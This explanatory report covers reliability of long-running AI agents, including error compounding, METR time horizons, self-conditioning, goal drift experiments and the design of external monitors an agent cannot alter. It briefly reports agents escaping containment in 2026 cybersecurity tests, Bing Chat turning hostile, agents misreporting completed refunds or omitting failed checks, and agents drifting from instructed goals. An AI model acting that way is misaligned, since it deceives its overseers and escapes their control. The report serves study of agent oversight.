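# The reliability of AI agents' decisions over long runs, and how to monitor them from outside

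## What a long-running agent is and what reliable decisions mean

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads text and chooses an action, a program carries the action out, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model itself only produces text, but the loop allows it to search a database, edit a file or pay out money. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages what the model can read. Some agents work for hours without a person stepping in, and some stay on one job for weeks. Over that time an agent makes thousands of decisions, and good decisions on the first day are only weak evidence that its decisions will be good on the twentieth.

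The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading developers. OpenAI describes systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives the plainest definition, describing agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". This definition is the most useful for checking an agent's work, because a person can inspect the inputs and outputs of each part of the loop.

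An online retailer might have an agent handle its refund requests for a month. The agent can look up an order, read the returns policy, issue a refund, write to the customer and ask a supervisor. A fixed rule requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above $500. At 200 requests a day, the agent would close about 6,000 cases that month.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the refund agent would go through the same steps. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one takes, a description of the agent's permissions and surroundings, and the user's message. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. For the refund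 agent, the instructions would contain the returns policy and the $500 rule, and the user's message might come from a customer whose coat arrived torn.

The scaffold sends this prompt to the model as tokens, which are integers standing for pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens one after another. The model's "choice" of action is whatever those tokens spell out, either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a lookup of the customer's order. The scaffold, not the model, runs the lookup. It then appends the request and the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. In this example, the order record shows a $180 coat delivered six days ago, so the model requests a $180 refund. The payment service returns a confirmation, and the model ends the turn with a closing message. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

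Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, and each new prompt begins with the old one, unchanged. The model has no memory of the case outside this prompt. Its next output depends on its weights (the numbers that training produced), the text in the prompt, and some chance in the computation. If the model looked up the wrong order at step three, that order is still in the prompt at step forty.

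An agent's closing message is also distinct from the work it did. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the files it has changed, while a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" marks the end of the turn. A refund agent can report a $180 refund when the payment record shows a different amount or no refund at all.

What the scaffold stores differs from what the model reads. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with three parts: a session, which is an append-only log of every event; a harness, which runs the loop; and a sandbox, where the model's code executes. Because the log is stored outside the harness, a new harness can resume from the last event after a crash. The log can hold the entire month, but that is usually too much for the context window, the text the model can read when making its next decision. Researchers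 call the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and results in one run its trajectory.

### What changes while the weights stay fixed

Nothing in this loop changes the model's weights. Unless somebody swaps the model, the refund agent runs on the same one on day 25 as on day 1, and only its environment differs. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing the environment around a model rather than the model itself. Changes to the environment can probably also make an agent less reliable.

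First, the history grows. Anthropic reports that every model recalls information from its context less accurately as the number of tokens rises, though the decline is less sharp in some. One reason is that the model relates every token to every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Another is that training data contains more short sequences than long ones. *Agent Memory* (2026) adds that models routinely lose facts in the middle of a long context. The decline is gradual, so a long case file can make the refund agent's decisions somewhat worse well before any visible failure.

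When the history nears the limit, the scaffold replaces earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its own history and then continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. Anthropic warns that discarding details is irreversible unless the original text survives elsewhere, and that it is hard to know which details later steps will need. Codex sends its standing instructions in a separate field from the history, so compaction doesn't change them. The $500 rule is safe from compaction if it is in that field. But if a supervisor mentions on day 4 that shipping costs count towards the $500, that remark is part of the history and lasts only as long as each summary repeats it.

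Agents also keep notes and other records between sessions. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, distinguish such agents by this persistence rather than by continuous running, so a support agent that carries a case across many sessions qualifies even if it is idle most of the day. The stored state includes open commitments, permissions and credentials as well as memories. A saved preference can silently set the arguments of a later tool call, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the search over memory ranks it higher. The refund agent might note in week one that a customer has proved their identity, then rely on that note in week three when somebody else is writing from the account. In the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or undoing it.

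The last of these changes is handover to other agents. A main agent may delegate a search to a sub-agent that reads tens of thousands of tokens and returns a digest of one or two thousand. Anthropic has also run coding sessions of several hours with separate planner, generator and evaluator agents, using structured files to carry context from one session to the next. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, caution that a stage with no new information only reprocesses the shared evidence and may drop something important. A fraud-checking sub-agent could report "no concerns" without mentioning that it failed to open the customer's photographs. They advise checking each consequential action against the original authorisation, because a permission can become less precise as agents summarise it for one another.

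### Reliability in four parts

In classical engineering, a system's reliability is the chance that it will do its job without failing for a set time under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that agents fit this definition yet. "Failure" is ambiguous for an agent because it can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. Its operating conditions also keep shifting. And it encounters requests, web pages and tools that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of demands from which to compute a failure rate. Pan and colleagues stay closer to the classical definition and hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence.

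How much these positions differ depends on the agent's job. The retailer can specify most of what Pan and colleagues ask for: the failures (an unapproved refund above $500, a wrong amount, a payout on an ineligible claim), the kinds of request to expect, and the period of one month. Nobody could specify these with much confidence for a general research assistant.

Rabanser and colleagues break reliability into four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power, rail and other industries. One of these, consistency, is how far an agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated under the same conditions. In their example, an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice, so two customers in identical circumstances could get opposite answers.

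Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions differ from normal. For example, a flight database might change its date format overnight from 2025-01-15 to Jan 15, 2025. A robust travel agent would still find the right departure instead of booking the wrong day or giving up.

An agent is predictable if people can use its stated confidence to judge when to trust it. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a software team that lets a code-reviewing agent block changes whenever it is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. A month later, the team finds that the agent's 90%-confidence warnings were right only 55% of the time and that dozens of sound changes have stalled.

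The remaining dimension is bounded severity, meaning that when the agent fails, the damage stays within acceptable limits. The Princeton researchers call this safety, in a deliberately narrow sense. Suppose two file-management agents each complete 80% of their tasks, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents. The second is less safe, even though their completion rates are the same. Risk is usually measured by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless leave safety out of their overall average, because good behaviour in 99% of cases can hide a catastrophe in the other 1%, which for the refund agent amounts to 60 cases a month.

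Reliability is different from capability. Two agents can both succeed on 60% of tasks, one always on the same 60% and the other on a different selection each time. The retailer could have staff handle the tasks that the first agent fails, but it couldn't do this with the second because it wouldn't know which tasks to give them. In tests of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of releases brought only small gains in reliability. They grant that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. How much unreliability matters depends on who acts on the output. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be useful to someone who reviews its work and still be unfit to issue refunds alone.

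Reliability is also different from alignment, which concerns whether the agent pursues the goal its users intend. Suppose the refund agent approves every claim under $500 because approvals end conversations quickly. Its decisions would be consistent, unaffected by how customers phrased their claims, and within its spending rule, but the retailer would lose money every day. A check that only compared the agent's behaviour with its own past would not detect the problem, so oversight also requires an independent statement of the agent's intended goal.

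### Three kinds of change

An agent's decisions can change within a single run, between runs or settings, and across weeks as people replace the models, tools and tasks. Distinguishing these kinds of change is useful because each calls for a different comparison.

Changes in an agent's behavior within a run come from its growing history, its summaries and its stored notes. In an early public case in 2023, the persona of Microsoft's Bing Chat shifted over long conversations, and it sometimes became hostile or declared its attachment to the user. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

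An agent's decisions can differ between runs even when the task and the starting text are identical. Rabanser and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever the models allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and server load. Changing the phrasing or the tool format adds further variation.

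When an agent changes over weeks, the cause is often a decision unrelated to its current task. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, and added context resets to the harness to compensate. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, which made the resets unnecessary. Pan and colleagues write that evidence of reliability expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its tools change, and that the affected parts then need testing again.

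From the outside, these changes can look the same. If the refund agent approved 70% of requests in week one and 80% in week three, its history may have lost a condition, a new model version may be more lenient, or customers may have better claims. The retailer could give the week-one requests to a fresh copy of the current agent in a test system that issues no refunds. An approval rate of 80% would point to the model, the tools or the instructions. If the rate was 70%, the retailer could then give the fresh copy the week-three requests. Approving 80% of those would suggest that the mix of claims had changed, while approving 70% would suggest a cause in the long run's own history. Each test needs several repetitions because results vary between runs. The cause also determines whether the agent has drifted, which means that its behaviour has changed lastingly from an earlier or specified baseline.

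### What makes a monitor external

An external monitor is a system outside the agent that judges the agent's behaviour from records and results, and that the agent cannot alter. The monitor must have its own records and reach its own decision, and the agent must have no write access to either. A second program that doesn't meet these conditions is not an external monitor.

The monitor needs a log written by the scaffold and the tools, and preferably evidence from a system the agent does not run, such as the payment processor's ledger. It cannot rely on the agent's notes, summaries and closing messages, because the model being monitored wrote them. Some summaries are also unreadable to people. Codex's current compaction step, for example, produces an encrypted item, so the retailer's staff could not check what it had kept. Pan and colleagues want the log to connect each task and system configuration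 to the information retrieved, tools used, memory changed, permissions checked, handovers made and effects produced, along with any human intervention and the severity of any failure.

A separate decision means that a component other than the agent judges the action, ideally one that does not make mistakes in the same cases. If the refund agent rereads and approves its own reasoning, the retailer has no independent check. Using another agent as the monitor helps less than one might hope because it inherits the same limitations as the agent it supervises, as Rabanser and colleagues observe. Rule-based monitors can offer formal guarantees but catch fewer new kinds of failure.

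Engineers have to build the bar on write access into the system, since instructions to the agent cannot replace it. Pan and colleagues propose routing tool calls, credential requests and external messages through a checkpoint "that the agent cannot disable or alter". Similarly, Anthropic first ran the model's code in the same container as the access credentials, then moved the credentials where that code could not reach them. A monitor's rules, alarm thresholds and logs need the same protection. The concern is practical, as reports from 2026 describe agents in cybersecurity tests that got past their nominal containment and affected real systems while ordinary safeguards were reduced or switched off.

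The refund agent's $500 rule can be written in the prompt or enforced by code in the payment service. In the prompt, it works only if the model follows it. Code in the payment service can reject any larger refund, whatever the model outputs, unless a supervisor's approval appears in a system the agent cannot edit. But this code won't stop an $80 refund on an ineligible claim, and it covers only actions that pass through the payment service. An agent can also create obligations for its owner through what it writes to customers. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, the airline refused to pay, and a tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible and ordered damages. The retailer's monitor therefore has to check the agent's outgoing messages as well as its payments.

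## How errors build up over many steps

A refund case might take the retailer's agent 20 steps, from reading the claim to sending the closing message. If each step goes right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the case, the agent gets about 82% of these cases right. For a case with 100 steps, the figure falls to about 37%. This calculation is the usual starting point for explaining why agents fail at long tasks. It leaves out that an early mistake can make later ones more likely, and that agents sometimes notice a mistake and recover.

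### The compounding formula

Let p be the probability that the agent performs one step correctly. The model assumes that p is the same at every step, that the result of one step doesn't affect another, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The probability of getting t steps right in a row is then p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. To find the task length at which the success rate falls to some level s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so the longest task the agent can complete at that success rate, called its horizon, is

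H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with p = 0.99 has a horizon of about 69 steps at a 50% success rate and 22 steps at 80%. With p = 0.999, the horizons are about 693 and 223 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress. The second agent would score less than one percentage point higher on a single-step test, but it can complete tasks about ten times as long.

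Researchers can check the formula against the ratio of an agent's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, which should be ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or about 3.1, whatever the value of p. An agent that completes 80% of tasks of a certain length should therefore complete half of the tasks about three times as long.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known data for checking this come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's 50% and 80% horizons on software tasks. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for an hour. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.

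The method needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and METR has struggled to find enough hard ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. A month later, it put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left little evidence of where its limit was. METR later called any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable.

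Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and describe work whose results are easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

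A one-week horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that a retailer can leave an agent alone for a week. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges that a program can score every task in the original set automatically and that few of the tasks punish mistakes, whereas a refund agent's mistakes cost money immediately. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use the company's models. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that the models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted.

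*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model can complete measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. A horizon therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and one measured in one scaffold may not apply to an agent that uses the same model in different software.

### The half-life argument

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding model to time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next minute is the same however long it has been working. Time is measured, as in METR's data, by how long a human would need to do the same work. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one eight-hour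 working day has a 50% chance of completing one day's work and a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Its 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of its half-life, or roughly seven minutes.

With this version, nobody has to decide what counts as a step, since a 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row. It also fitted the data available at the time reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4, which is not far from the predicted 3.1 given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

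People did better than the constant-hazard model predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so under that model they should have completed only about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long. They completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at repairing their mistakes, but Ord notes that the result could also come from averaging over people with different skill levels.

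The ratio for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, is much further from what a constant hazard predicts. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

Differences in task difficulty can produce this gap even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 30 hours. The agent's overall success rate falls to 80% for tasks of about 22 minutes, because it already fails many of the hard ones. But it doesn't fall to 50% until tasks are about 130 minutes long, because the agent still completes nearly all of the easy ones. The ratio between these two lengths is about 6, and a wider spread of difficulty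 would make it larger.

Users can therefore infer less about a particular task from the 80% horizon than it seems. The retailer's agent might handle claims for torn coats almost perfectly but often fail on claims that involve two orders and a gift card, even if a person needs the same time for both. An average success rate across the two would be too low for the coat claims and too high for the gift card claims.

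### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord changed his view in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that allows the hazard to rise or fall during a task. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. Hamilton estimated values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that the hazard for AI agents falls as a task goes on, so they do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. If he is right, an agent that has made it through the first few hours of a task needs less monitoring than one that has just started.

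Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data can't support this conclusion. In a mixed set of tasks, agents fail the hard ones early, and the long tasks they complete are mostly easy. The average hazard therefore falls even if the risk within each task stays constant or rises. Ord himself raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that a curve of the kind METR fits is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard when a model's 50% horizon is more than four times its 80% horizon, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is well above four.

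Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour version. If the hazard rises, the two-hour version is harder because its second hour is riskier than its first. Zhao used this comparison to reanalyse METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For all five leading models in METR's original data, runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard.

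The evidence from METR's newer data is weaker. The same comparison pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test, but for none of ten models when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks with measured human times. The analysis also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which the data can't confirm. Even a rising hazard could mean either that errors compound within a task or that tasks become harder for agents faster than human working time suggests. Researchers need to vary the length of the same task to separate these explanations.

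### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between -99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" was worth 88 and "coach" -31, the total after those two words was 57. The model didn't have to plan anything or know anything beyond the dictionary, so its mistakes could only come from carrying out the steps.

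The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Under this rule, one mistake doesn't automatically make every later turn incorrect, and a constant error rate would appear as a flat line. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, so p was not constant.

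The models were almost perfect at adding pairs of numbers, and at looking numbers up when that was the whole task. Their accuracy declined when they had to keep a running total, and declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. An agent handling refunds does something similar when it tracks how much it has already paid a customer.

The decline had two possible causes. The growing text could make the model less accurate regardless of its content, as the previous section described, or the model's own mistakes in that text could make further mistakes more likely. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled the share of errors. A drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 with an error-free history would be due to the length of the text, and any further drop as they added errors would be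 due to the errors.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell steadily further as the share of errors in the history increased. The researchers call the second effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models are trained largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. The same tendency to continue earlier behaviour can also contribute to goal drift.

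Larger models were much more accurate over long runs. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors, and within the tested families self-conditioning became stronger with size. A retailer that switches to a larger model may therefore get an agent that is less likely to make a first mistake but no better at avoiding further mistakes after it.

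Training models to reason before answering helped far more. Qwen3 models trained this way with reinforcement learning kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One reason may be that this training rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another may be that the scaffold removed the reasoning from previous turns, and the new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Simply asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from making later ones more likely.

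Thinking also let models do more in a single turn, whereas even the largest models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. When using thinking, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The other remedies that Sinha and colleagues tried were less successful:

- Asking the model to check its previous total before each new turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors during the checks. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) similarly found that models rarely correct mistakes in their own reasoning unless the same text is labelled as coming from elsewhere.
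- Taking a majority vote over several answers produced only a small gain.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, since it then saw fewer of its old mistakes. This suits a running total, where the last value is all that matters. A refund agent would lose the supervisor's remark from day 4.

Adding up numbers is very different from an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks that other researchers had annotated. They looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating a mistake until it failed. They estimate that this pattern, which resembles self-conditioning, appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These shares are rough because judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such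 tasks, and an agent can repeat a mistake because it never had the information to avoid it. Nobody altered the histories in these runs to see whether the repetition would stop.

None of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested is newer than 2025, and they say that further training could change the results. The closest follow-up, *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to contain structurally similar errors. The effect persisted even when the model received outside feedback or correctly verified the earlier work itself. Fine-tuning and cleaning up the context recovered only part of the loss. These results are a reason to doubt that thinking protects a model from its earlier mistakes in every setting, although the study was not a replication, because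 the models saw failed attempts at reasoning problems instead of a long record of small steps.

### Recovery

The compounding formula treats every mistake as final. A simple two-state model, which is the author's own illustration and not a published result, shows what changes if an agent can recover. Suppose that the agent is either on track or in a wrong state, for example because it is working from the wrong order. At each step, it goes from on track to wrong with probability e and from wrong back to on track with probability r. Over a long run, the agent must enter the wrong state as often as it leaves it. If w is the share of steps that it spends there, then (1 − w) × e = w × r, which gives

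w = e / (e + r)

If an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step (e = 0.01) and a 5% chance of recovering at each step after that (r = 0.05), it spends about 17% of its steps in the wrong state. Making recovery five times as likely (r = 0.25) cuts this to 4%, because an average error then lasts 4 steps instead of 20. Making errors five times as rare (e = 0.002) would reduce it by exactly the same amount. If r is zero, the agent eventually goes wrong and stays wrong, as in the compounding formula.

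The illustration is optimistic in some respects. Self-conditioning would make e grow or r shrink as mistakes accumulate. Returning to the right state also doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. For example, if it pays three customers the wrong amount before it notices the error, those payments have already been made.

Some evidence suggests that recovering from an error can help an agent later in the same run. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error on their own went on to recover from 56.8% of later errors. The rate was 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one and 47.5% when it was of a different type. Selection may explain some of this difference, since a type of error that an agent has already overcome is probably one of the easier types. Still, a corrected mistake in the agent's history may affect later steps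 differently from an uncorrected one.

The value of r also depends on whether the agent gets any sign that it has made a mistake. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 14 agents in a shared survival game for seven hours. The agents used the same scaffold but 14 different models, including several of the strongest available in autumn 2026. They had to find food, make equipment, build shelters and fight. The researchers judged their progress from the game server's records instead of the agents' own reports.

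When the game signalled a problem, the agents usually overcame it. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some, and every agent that tried to build in a forbidden place eventually found a permitted one. But some recovered very slowly. The agent running on MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections for invalid building sites before it settled on valid ones. It would have a low r in the two-state model even though it recovered.

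The agents did worse when nothing signalled a problem. The game's housing guide explained on one page how to build a shelter from 37 pieces and how to fit a lock, which needed only two units of wood and one of stone. Five agents completed all 37 pieces, after hundreds of actions spent gathering and carrying materials. Three of them then fitted the lock, but the other two, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on to other activities as soon as the counter reached 37 out of 37. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept the agents focused on the pieces, and that the lock was easy to overlook because it had no counter. Each agent had only one run, so chance could explain the difference. An agent might also have decided that a lock wasn't worth the trouble.

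The refund agent gets feedback on some mistakes but not others. If it tries to pay $510 without approval, the payment service rejects the payment and the agent can ask a supervisor. But if a summary leaves out that shipping costs count towards the $500 limit, the agent can refund a $490 coat and then $20 for shipping as separate payments, and nothing indicates that it has broken a rule. The retailer could have the payment service add up all payments on an order before applying the limit, so that the agent would receive a rejection for this mistake too.

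## How an agent loses hold of its goal and instructions

In the shipping example, the refund agent breaks a rule because a summary left the rule out. An agent can also stray from an instruction that is still in its context window, word for word. The payment records would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A lost rule is easy to restore once somebody notices it is missing. An agent that has the rule but doesn't follow it is responding more strongly to something else in its context.

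### Measuring goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's lasting move away from the goal it was instructed to pursue. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reported the first systematic measurement of it. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since replaced. Each agent managed a share portfolio for a fictional firm. Its system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and traded through simulated tools. The researchers sorted the shares into those that served this goal and those that served a competing one, such as profit, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

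The experiments used four settings. In the baseline, the agent had only its instructions and an empty portfolio. Under adversarial pressure, it also received emails from unhappy stakeholders, news of more successful competitors and distracting questions, though no message contained an explicit instruction to change its goal. In goal switching, the agent had system prompt instructions to pursue profit until it met a set target and then return to cutting emissions. The fourth setting combined goal switching with adversarial pressure.

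The score for drift through action is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in the baseline run, minus the same share in the test run. If the share falls from 80% in the baseline run to 60% under pressure in the test run, the score is 0.2. Negative differences count as 0, so the score ranges from 0 to 1.

Drift through inaction applies only after a goal switch, when the agent should sell the stocks it bought for the earlier goal. The score is the fraction of the final portfolio still in those stocks, minus the same fraction in the baseline. An agent that ends with 45% of its portfolio in high-emission companies it should have sold, compared with 5% in the baseline, would score 0.4. A refund agent could drift through action by paying a claim it should refuse, or through inaction by never closing a claim it was told to close.

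The wording of the goal greatly affected how much agents drifted under pressure. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Calling it the agent's "one and only goal" and instructing the agent to ignore the other goal significantly reduced drift in every model, nearly eliminating it.

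Even with the stronger prompt, all the agents except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially after a goal switch, and GPT-4o mini did so after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. It never showed drift through action in 240 runs. Its only drift was in the hardest conditions, where it kept a few shares it should have sold.

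Scores for inaction were consistently higher than scores for action. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares, but it kept more of the wrong ones as the profit phase grew longer. A monitor that checked only new purchases would have missed this.

Arike and colleagues also asked each agent at the end of a run which goal it was following, and the answers were consistent with the measured drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs.

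### Why longer runs caused more drift

A longer profit phase puts more text between the instruction and the decision. It also gives the agent a longer record of its own profit-seeking purchases, and the agent may continue that pattern. Arike and colleagues tested these two explanations separately.

To test distance, one experiment replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than in the original runs, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift through inaction. To test imitation, another experiment kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original runs tended to drift most again.

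These results favour imitation, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call them "only suggestive evidence". The test's design is also weak because an agent that copies nonsense can't call its tools, so it receives the maximum drift score without pursuing the competing goal.

Imitation would explain why the stronger prompt worked under pressure and failed after a switch. An agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its earlier choices, but after a switch it has to choose differently. The mechanism resembles self-conditioning, except that the copied behaviour need not be a mistake, since the profit-seeking purchases were correct when the agent made them.

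### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents imitate the record in their context, a reliable agent might go wrong when it continues an unreliable agent's work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and the standard and reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models were much stronger than those in the earlier study, though newer ones have since replaced them too.

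When they worked from the start, all the models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, with only minor fluctuations. Each model also took over for 10 steps from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted towards cutting emissions during its own 30 steps. The system prompt still gave profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually seemed to identify the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Every takeover began from the same GPT-4o mini run, and results varied considerably between repetitions, so the ranking of models is less certain than the overall effect.

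Goal switching was harder. In the longer version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps cutting emissions, then 10 steps in which it should have pursued profit, before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within 10 steps. Most of the others knew which goal to follow and invested new money correctly, but they again drifted through inaction by not selling the environmental shares already in the portfolio. An agent's stated goal therefore predicted its behaviour less well here than in the 2025 study.

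Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. When the system prompt explicitly required the agent to use its entire budget, including existing holdings, GPT-5-mini went from partial to consistent recovery. The other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse.

An agent's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually adopted it. If the retailer tightens its returns policy mid-month, editing the agent's instructions may not be enough to make it follow the new policy.

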